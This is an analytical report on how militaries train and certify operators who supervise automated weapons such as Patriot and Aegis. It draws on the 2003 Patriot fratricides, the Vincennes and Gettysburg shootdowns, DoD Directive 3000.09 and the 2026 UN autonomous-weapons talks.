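The British board of inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms or the particular missiles Iraq had. The sergeant's mental model has the same gap about steep descents.

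### An order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They kept batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

On 2 April, Patriot screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley says the director only wanted them to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, the order amounted to permission to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptors destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

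Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot, under pressure, what his order would do. Either would be a failure to predict what the machine would do. The people involved also failed to communicate. The director meant one thing by "ready", the battery's equipment was set up to do another, and nobody pointed this out in time.

Riggs (2004) gives more detail in his investigation *Blue On Blue*. He is a television reporter who had travelled with the battery before the shootdown, but he relies on unnamed Army sources for the event itself. They told him that several batteries appeared to be tracking the missile, and that its predicted point of impact was the battery's own position. The operators could have opened a display showing whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or the slower speed of an aircraft, but the interceptors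 launched before anyone could check.

About 100 miles farther south, another battery's screen then showed White's lead aircraft as a missile too. Its officers had an order to launch, but they had more time, so they checked the flight data first and held their fire. The next day, the battery that had killed White saw 15 missile symbols at once. It had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed the symbols were friendly aircraft. If they had been missiles, that distrust could have been disastrous.

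Accounts of White's death differ. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference created a false track, and that the interceptor's seeker then found the F/A-18 because it happened to be nearby. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the aircraft itself for a missile. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

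The disagreement extends to training. Central Command found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the summary described in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* did not specify which ones. If Central Command was right, the crews may have needed more practice in following procedure. Hawley maintains that they did what the Army had trained them to do, and he thinks they already had too much of that kind of practice. He also objected when an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the interceptor in flight, because he thought the board was judging with hindsight.

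### What the drills left out

In 2004 the general in charge of Fort Bliss, then the home of the Army's air defence school, asked how to keep Patriot crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army Research Laboratory investigated, and Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively and had not prepared crews to supervise it.

Part of Hawley's complaint is that by 2003 the training was too short for so complex a system. After the 1991 war, he says, the Army gave operators and crews less training and staffed the batteries with less experienced people. He does not say how long the courses lasted or how long they should have been.

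The Army's inquiry had criticised training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking, and Hawley agrees. Units considered a crew ready for duty if it could carry out the drills. Suppose an instructor marks each step of a drill, from the appearance of a missile symbol to the launch. Unless the symbol is sometimes wrong, a crew that understands how the software assigns it will get the same marks as a crew that doesn't.

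Hawley calls the performance of crews trained this way "brittle", a word engineers use for software that handles unusual situations badly. Those are the situations in which the crew is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. If it can't, he argues, a weapon nominally under human supervision is in practice fully automatic. He wants instructors to present difficult cases that make trainees work out when to trust the system and when to look further.

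The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, also found that the Army had taught operators to trust the software. The board thought this training suited a heavy missile attack but not the war in Iraq. In 30 days there, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

With so many friendly aircraft flying, even very accurate software can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it wrongly shows a missile on one friendly sortie in 4,100. It would identify about 99.98% of friendly sorties correctly, but over the month it would show ten false missiles and nine real ones. A crew that fired at every missile symbol would be wrong more often than right. In a war with 900 enemy missiles and the same number of friendly sorties, only about 1% of the symbols would be false. Operators could not tell from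 the screen which kind of war they were in, so someone has to teach them to consider how many friendly aircraft are flying for each enemy missile.

### What the Army changed

Hawley credits the Army with several changes, most importantly accepting that Patriot is not always right. The Army also increased oversight of decisions to fire, added incidents like those of 2003 to the training, and taught operators how to question the system's classifications. During the war, after White's death, the Air Force, which controls Patriot's operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley reports that similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

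He did not think the changes were enough. The Army had mostly added material to old courses without making them much longer, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became truly proficient. During tests of new Patriot software, crews continued to have incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

Hawley himself says that more training might not solve all of this. He writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous weapon. Like Endsley, he doubts that people can watch automation for hours and still step in quickly when it fails. Simulators are of limited help because the extreme situations in which operators matter most are also the hardest to simulate. Hawley still accepts that a weapon may need to run automatically when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, because people could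 not decide on each launch fast enough.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes how the crew mistook it for a fighter. An operator picked up a military IFF signal from a plane on the ground at the airport and wrongly matched it to the airliner. Aegis also detected the airliner's civilian signal. But the officer coordinating air defence knew that Iranian military aircraft transmitted both kinds, so the civilian signal did not seem to rule out a fighter.

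The officer had a sailor check the published flight schedule, but the sailor found no match. The command centre was dark, the schedule involved a change of time zone, and the flight was late. The captain then received a report that an F-14 fighter had taken off. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending. The captain ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed nearly 300 people.

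The Vincennes crew had trained with the Aegis radar for a year, including in simulated combat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*. They had never faced the pressure of a real battle. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the Navy's lead investigator, concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that his team recommended psychological profiles for crews and clearer displays as well as better training. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci played down the crew's individual errors.

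Unlike the Patriot cases, the Vincennes was a failure of situation awareness. The crew misidentified one aircraft at one moment, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they misunderstood how Aegis worked. Their general knowledge made the mistake easier to accept, since Iranian military aircraft did transmit both signals. Each person who passed on the wrong identification also gave the next one more reason to believe it, so the crew came to share a false belief.

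A longer course about the equipment might therefore have done little good. Practice in checking a colleague's claim against the screen amid shouting and gunfire seems more relevant, although no inquiry could establish that it would have saved the airliner. The design may still have been partly to blame, even though the radar's measurements were correct. Fogarty's team evidently thought the crew needed displays that were easier to read.

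### Comparing the Army and the Navy

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to argue that an organisation can make automation bias more or less likely. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, either by following its wrong recommendations or by failing to act when it gives no warning. In their view, the Army encouraged this bias through its guidance, its drills and its confidence after 1991. They note that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the launch, so requiring human approval did not prevent the mistake.

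Kahn and colleagues argue that the Navy relied less on automation than the Army did. Aegis teams can identify aircraft by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warns them that identification friend or foe (IFF) may not work, and describes their training as never-ending. Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes as a case where a bias against automation did harm, and conclude that neither approach removes the risk.

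That conclusion seems safe, but the contrast behind it is less certain. The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it doesn't establish what that crew had learned. Under its guidance, sailors who are short of time should also assume that an aircraft is an enemy if they can't get the correct IFF response. The Patriot crew that killed the Tornado's airmen could have given the same justification for firing. The Vincennes crew believed a real signal that Aegis had received but attached it to the wrong aircraft, so they did not simply disregard the system.

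The record also cannot show which service trains its operators better. That comparison would require the rate of mistakes per encounter with friendly aircraft, but the record contains only a few notorious accidents over several decades. The ships and batteries also operated in different surroundings, which makes them harder to compare.

### A cruiser that had been away

A more recent Aegis accident is better evidence about team practice. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for a cruise missile fired by Houthi forces in Yemen. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second interceptor passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18.

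The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman's group, but it had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before it shot down a Navy F/A-18, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It had rejoined the group three days before the accident and took no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis. In its published summary, the U.S. Navy lists three contributory causes: too few opportunities to train together, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake.

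These are failures of teamwork more than of knowledge about Aegis, and they support the case for practising with the people one will work with. But the ship's IFF and its data link with other units also kept failing, and the sailors on duty did not know that IFF was down. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) likewise describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy still judged that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given the information he had. It has since begun 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million to correct faults in Aegis.

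### How much the record attributes to training

The British board listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, one of which covered both Patriot crew training and the doctrine on when to fire. The others included the broad classification criteria and the rules of engagement. The battery had poor contact with its headquarters because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It also had not loaded one set of IFF codes. The Tornado's IFF was faulty, and its crew probably had no warning of the fault. Planners had routed returning aircraft without considering where the Patriot batteries were, and the instructions for flying without IFF were misleading.

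The board thought that a working encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the launch, and that a delay by the crew probably would have too. When an accident requires several failures to coincide, correcting any one of them prevents it. In that sense, each of three such failures would be responsible for 100% of the accident. Since these shares add up to 300%, we can't conclude that training was responsible for an eighth of the accident.

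Training operators to check the flight data helps only if the weapon leaves them time to check it. The Tornado's crew might well have survived if better training had taught the operators how broad the criteria were and they had used more of the minute they had. There was less time in White's case. The officers further south presumably had much the same training, but they avoided a second shootdown because they had longer to look.

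The crews lacked information as well as practice. According to an internal Army report quoted by Riggs, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. A warning would have taken almost no effort, but it might not have been enough, because the battery that killed White had already seen many false tracks and the one in this incident looked different. The crew also could not practise telling false tracks from real ones, because the manufacturer's trainer had tried and failed to reproduce the false tracks on the system.

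The Defense Science Board identified three main shortfalls, and training was only part of one of them. The first two were unreliable IFF and poor sharing of information between air-defence systems. Many exercises had already exposed the IFF problem, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The third was the way Patriot operated, where the board wanted changes to software and displays as well as training.

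The accidents also give a one-sided picture of what the drills achieved. Crews with the same training engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The crews' speed and trust in the system may have helped. Training them to hesitate could have saved three airmen, but it could also have let a missile through.

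Hawley's view deserves extra weight because he formed it before the event. He warned in a 1992 paper that the Army was heading for trouble with automatic mode, and a specialist on the Army's inquiry later told him he had predicted everything that happened. But he based the paper on research into automation in general, including its design and its effects on people, so the accurate prediction does not separate training from other possible causes. The Army could learn more when it tests new Patriot software by having some crews practice Hawley's difficult cases beforehand and others do the usual drills, then giving both groups situations they don't expect. Hawley describes crews making mistakes in such software tests, but he does not describe a comparison of this kind.

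## What militaries require and provide for operators today

The US armed services must train the people who operate autonomous weapons and certify that they have done so. Each service decides how long its courses last, whether crews train together, and whether anyone checks what operators have understood. Outsiders can read the rules but see very little of the training.

### What the US directive asks for

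The U.S. Department of Defense sets its rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, a 2023 policy that also defines both terms. The directive covers these weapons from design to use, but excludes mines, cyber tools, unarmed drones and anything that isn't a weapon.

The directive requires each service to "certify that operators have been trained in system capabilities, doctrine, and TTPs" (tactics, techniques and procedures, the military's standard ways of doing a job). Each service must also set up training, and review it periodically, so that operators and commanders "understand the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy" in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes.

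Understanding a weapon's limitations is close to having an accurate taskwork model of it. If the sergeant doesn't know that her battery misclassifies steeply descending aircraft as missiles, the training has not done what the directive requires. Including commanders makes sense because the lieutenant can also order a stop.

But the certificate covers only whether training took place. An officer could honestly certify the sergeant even if her course never mentioned steep descents, or mentioned them briefly and she has since forgotten. The directive doesn't require anyone to test whether an individual operator can predict what the weapon will do.

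It also does not set a number of training hours or require people to train with the teammates they will serve with. The clause closest to requiring joint training makes one senior official responsible for policy on both individual training and the "collective training programs of military units and staffs". Collective training means training as a unit, so a policy under this clause could require the sergeant and the lieutenant to practise together in a simulator, but it could also require much less.

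Some of these omissions are defensible. The directive applies to everything from homing missiles to warships' air defences, and no single number of training hours would suit them all. Researchers have also rarely compared different amounts of the same team training, so the drafters couldn't have looked up the right number for any one weapon. The lack of a test is harder to excuse, because instructors could ask operators to predict the weapon's response to simulated tracks, as described earlier, after a course of any length.

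The department's requirements for testing the weapon are more detailed. When engineers change the software, testers must check that critical safety features still work and identify any new states the system can enter. If the weapon uses AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly with new data. No clause expressly requires the service to retrain operators after such a change. A careful service might interpret its duty to certify operators as covering the new behaviour. Otherwise, it could install the more accurate but less compatible update described earlier and leave the sergeant watching for the wrong mistakes until the next periodic review of her course.

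### Who checks the training

For some autonomous weapons, officials outside the service also examine the training. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before the service fields it. The second group verifies that the training, displays and procedures together have been shown to let people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. It also checks that adequate training exists and that operators and commanders use it.

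A demonstration is a better standard than a certificate, although the directive doesn't specify what the demonstration must include. A test with ten hand-picked operators might show that people can learn to supervise the weapon without showing that the sergeant has learned to.

The review before development has no item on training. Officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment, but nobody has to show at this stage that real operators can learn to use the system. By the second review, the designers may have fixed the warning time and screen layout. If the demonstration then goes badly, a longer course will probably be the cheapest remedy, even if five more seconds of warning would help more.

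The sergeant's battery would not need either review. The department exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided the intended targets are equipment, not people. Patriot and Aegis seem to qualify in their usual role. The exemption may reflect long familiarity with such weapons, but the Army had operated Patriot for nearly 20 years when its crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

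| System | Must the service certify its operators under the directive? | Do senior officials check the training before use? |
|---|---|---|
| The sergeant's battery | Yes | No |
| A homing missile fired at a target the operator has selected | Yes | No |
| A weapon that finds and attacks tanks in a valley by itself | Yes | Yes, unless they obtain a waiver |
| Targeting software that isn't part of a weapon | No | No |

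The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The service must still certify its operators, but the waiver removes the outside check. The weapons that receive waivers are probably the ones crews have had the least time to practise with.

### How much confidence is sufficient

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the original edition of the directive, required testing, training and doctrine to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated. The 2023 edition weakened the wording to "provide sufficient confidence" that they would.

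Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants much stricter rules, judged that the new edition revised the policy without radically changing it. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also thought the new edition clarified the old policy more than it changed it.

The newer wording is more realistic, since no amount of testing or training can ensure that a complex weapon never attacks the wrong thing. But officials still have to decide how much confidence is enough. They could accept the ten-hour test described earlier, where about 300 simulated emergencies with no mistakes would give an army 95% confidence that a battery crew errs less than 1% of the time. Or they could require 99% confidence that the crew errs in fewer than one emergency in 1,000, which would take about 4,600 emergencies and more than 150 hours.

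The clause on what operators understand still uses the word "ensure". Read literally, it requires a service to ensure that operators understand a weapon, although the service itself needs only sufficient confidence in that weapon.

### A new edition is overdue

In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and called for a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The memorandum also directs the department to adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

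The 90 days ended on 3 September. No new edition had appeared by the end of that month, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in RTVI's Russian-language article *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"). The January 2023 edition, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) had listed as the most recent in March, was therefore still the latest.

Yearly reviews could improve training if officials used them to add requirements based on what crews had learned about their weapons' mistakes. They could also leave instructors rewriting courses to match new definitions and approval rules. In either case, operators would need another way to learn about software changes made between reviews.

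### Training in the UN talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bans or restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively harmful, and its 128 states parties have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. A group of government experts does most of the drafting.

Training came up early and caused little visible controversy. Digital Watch's summary of the group's work, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, describes an earlier report in which the experts called for adequate training for operators. The CCW GGE on LAWS's working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), would require states to make sure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. States would do this partly by testing the weapon in realistic simulations, and partly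 by giving operators and their chain of command "appropriate guidance, training and instructions".

Like the American directive, this passage does not set a number of training hours or require joint practice or a test of what the operator has learned. It leaves those decisions to each government, so one that thought a two-hour briefing appropriate could claim to have complied.

The experts adopted a final report in early September 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft from 3 September. According to the Washington Post's sources, cited by RTVI, American and Russian diplomats removed several requirements within about 15 hours on the last day of the session, including that a person verify targets selected by AI and that weapons work predictably and reliably. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* adds that the United States had sought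 more flexibility on human judgment.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists further deletions, including references to explainability and to the design and development of weapons. The final text still affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. Human Rights Watch does not say whether the training clause was cut or kept.

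Losing the references to predictability could matter more to operators than the wording on training. Instructors can teach the sergeant what the battery will do only if its behaviour follows a pattern that a person can learn. If a government fielded a weapon without such a pattern, its crews could train for months and still be unable to predict what it will do. The cut to design and development also matters, because designers make many of the decisions that determine how much an operator has to learn.

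In November 2026, the convention's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an international instrument. They will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, which would address unpredictability through a ban rather than through operator training.

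The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any state can block a proposal. These talks are therefore unlikely to give operators a legal right to any particular training before 2028, if ever.

### Soldiers and prototypes at Fort Bragg

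The rules don't show how much practice operators get. Two exercises in 2026 give some idea of what American soldiers do with new machines, but not of how Britain, Israel, China or Ukraine train their operators.

*How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) describes Project Sandhills 2.0, a trial held at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in August. The Army wanted to know how unmanned systems could help troops get through obstacles defended by an enemy. Soldiers planned routes for small Bumblebee V2 drones and operated them on a range. The trial also included autonomous trucks, drone swarms, robots that clear obstacles, mine detectors and a turret for stopping enemy drones.

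The turret could not act without a person's authorisation. If the operator selects each target in this way, the turret is a semi-autonomous weapon, and supervising it differs from the sergeant's job. When the turret's operator is distracted, the turret does not fire and an enemy drone gets through. The sergeant's battery fires unless the sergeant stops it, so an operator who has only practised authorising fire has not learned to notice within ten seconds that the battery should be stopped.

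Soldiers and companies used the trial to collect feedback for future equipment. This is a sensible way to improve a weapon, but it has limited value for training the crew because the changes can make an operator's mental model out of date. If she complains that a drone turns too late, for example, the next version may turn earlier. She may still have learned more lasting things, such as how to plan a route or when to expect a lost signal.

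Testing many machines on one problem can show how they get in each other's way, which a course on a single machine cannot. Five kinds of machine make ten pairs that could interfere with each other, as the repair robots did in Gervits's virtual spacecraft when they kept travelling to the same wing. Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, two retired soldiers whose analysis Oliverio discusses, argue that autonomy will matter most when there are enough machines to change how a whole brigade fights. If they are right, operators will find it harder to learn how many machines interact than to learn to predict one.

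### A robot with a machine gun in Morocco

At African Lion 2026, an American-led exercise with 30 partner nations, the Army tried out a robot vehicle called ULTRA. According to CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), the operator picks a destination with a few clicks on a laptop, and the vehicle drives itself there, avoiding obstacles. The operator fires its machine gun remotely.

ULTRA drives autonomously, but its weapon is not autonomous, so the operator doesn't have to predict when the gun will fire. She does have to predict what route the vehicle will take and where it will stop, because these determine what the gun can hit and who might be standing in front of it.

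That could change without the vehicle looking much different. A representative of its manufacturer, Overland AI, told CBS that the machine could in principle decide for itself when to open fire. Under the 2023 directive, that change would make it a new autonomous weapon requiring senior approval. The exemption for defending bases and crewed vehicles would not cover a robot that attacked enemy soldiers. Officials would therefore have to verify its training before the Army could use it, unless they obtained a waiver. An operator with a hundred hours on the old version would know how the vehicle drives but have no experience of how the gun selects targets.

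Soldiers from the 173rd Airborne Brigade's innovation team took part, and more than a dozen contractors came to show their products. The team's leader estimated that in one exercise two robots had replaced about 40 people. This could save lives in an assault. It also puts more responsibility on the few people who control the robots, because the robots send back only what their sensors detect and there are no longer 40 soldiers in different positions who could notice a mistake.

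Results from such an exercise may not carry over to ordinary units. An innovation team probably attracts people who like new equipment and learn it quickly. When the manufacturer's staff are nearby, they can explain or correct a robot's odd behaviour on the spot, but a sergeant on a night shift has to rely on her memory and the people beside her. CBS doesn't say how long the operators had trained, whether they practised with the same partners, or whether they rehearsed what to do when the vehicle failed.

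### Targeting software is a separate case

At the same exercise, officers hundreds of miles from the mock battlefield used Maven, a system that analyses battlefield data and helps commanders decide what to attack. A lieutenant colonel told CBS that a decision took three minutes, when five years earlier it might have taken two or three hours. A person approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to strike it.

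Maven helped people choose a target but didn't fire at it. Operators of such software have to make a different prediction from the sergeant's, namely when its recommendations are likely to be wrong and what information it may have missed. If the battery makes a mistake, the sergeant can look at the object's track on her screen, but an officer given a recommendation based on thousands of reports can't check them all in three minutes. Training would have to teach him which ones to check.

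CSIS argues that the software connecting sensors, targets and weapons should count as a weapon system in its own right, and that armed forces should develop doctrine, tactics and training for it. The argument is persuasive when the software determines the outcome and the person merely agrees. CBS does not describe what the officer in the Moroccan drill examined during those three minutes, so it is unclear whether he controlled the strike.

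The distinction between the two jobs may also be fading. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports on an April 2026 revision of the American military's targeting doctrine. The revised doctrine describes a future move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would make the officer's job more like the sergeant's. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, so the revision is better evidence of what planners expect than of current practice.

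### Making robotics a career

Who trains, and for how long, depends partly on whether operating the machine is a person's main job. In late 2026, the Pentagon was preparing to decide this for robotics. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a 30 November memo set a 4 December deadline for directing the services on career fields and ratings for robotics. Career fields and ratings are military job categories, and "rating" is the Navy's term for an enlisted sailor's occupation.

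A career field would make long training easier to justify, though it would not guarantee that the training was good. An army gets little return from a two-month course if the soldier goes back to driving a truck afterwards. If she spends ten years working with robots, the army can spread the cost of the course over several postings. She would have to rebuild her teamwork model each time she joined a new crew, but she could keep her taskwork model if the crew used the same weapon.

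The same memo covers the creation of Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters that will bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. Its planners want it to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. According to the mission statement Vincent quotes, the command is to build unmanned systems rapidly, at a scale and price that give the United States an advantage. The statement does not explicitly mention preparing operators, though the planners may intend to cover that elsewhere.

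The Army has its own new organisation, the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. According to Oliverio, it will bring autonomous equipment into many kinds of units, including training units, and some of that equipment is due in service by fiscal 2028, which ends in September 2028. Instructors therefore have less than two years from the command's creation to write courses for these machines, some of which are prototypes. The Army doesn't plan to assess one of them, a robotic system for breaching minefields, until early 2027.

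If the weapons arrive on time and the courses don't, the first crews will have to learn on duty. The schedule doesn't prove that this will happen, because an army can develop a simulator alongside a weapon, and Ramakrishnan's firefighting experiment suggests that people can apply skills learned in a simulator to a physical robot. But a simulator built early will teach the behaviour of an early prototype unless someone keeps the simulator up to date.

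### What a recent audit found

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and making tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the findings.

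The auditors asked one official from each project about a 2021 memo on responsible AI, whose recommendations include monitoring the department's AI systems in real time. Most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the memo. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with it, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

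A lack of monitoring would eventually affect training. Suppose the battery begins to misclassify aircraft that turn sharply after a software update. If someone reviews its classifications every week, instructors can add sharp turns to the next drill. Otherwise, they may keep teaching the old list of faults until a crew discovers the new one, possibly by shooting down a misclassified aircraft.

The GAO also found a shortage of people to teach the guidelines. The office that helps manage this education had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Officials on the projects said more access to people who knew the guidelines would help.

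This is a documented gap in one kind of training for the people who develop AI systems, not for the crews who use them. The GAO did not examine whether operators could predict what their weapons would do. The ten projects it reviewed came from more than 300, and some were at an early stage. Even if the auditors had chosen the ten at random, three uncertain answers would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 7% to 65% of all projects. The findings show that some projects have an oversight problem, but not how common it is.

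### Missing training and unpublished training

Official investigators with access to the people and records involved have shown that a few American crews were inadequately trained, including those of the Patriot batteries in 2003 and the cruiser Gettysburg in 2024. No comparable investigation covers the operators at Fort Bragg or in Morocco. Their preparation may have been excellent, and the public accounts give no reason to assume otherwise.

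Armed forces have good reasons to keep some details of their training secret, so a lack of published detail is not necessarily a sign of poor training. An army can safely publish less of a course that teaches crews about a weapon's faults well. For example, the most useful lesson in the sergeant's course is that the battery mistakes steeply descending aircraft for missiles. An enemy who read this could send decoys in steep descents to make the battery waste its interceptors.

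Secrecy can also hide how little training a course provides. The directive doesn't require services to publish their certificates or the number of training hours behind them. The revised targeting doctrine isn't classified, but Bloomberg reports that the department has not released it and that the newest public version dates from 2018. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the unpublished guidance is thorough.

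The department could publish some training facts without helping an enemy. The length of a course, the share of crews who trained with their current partners, and the number of days since they last practised don't reveal a weapon's errors. The Navy released this kind of figure after the Gettysburg accident, when it disclosed how few days the cruiser had spent with its group.

Auditors with security clearance could go further and test the operators. They might visit 50 crews without notice, show each operator 20 recorded tracks, and ask which ones the weapon would fire at and which of those launches they should stop. They could publish the average score and keep the tracks secret. If crews averaged 19 out of 20 on the weapon's known faults, it would be hard to argue that they needed months more training on it. If they averaged 11, little better than guessing on a yes-or-no question, the certificates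 would be worth very little.
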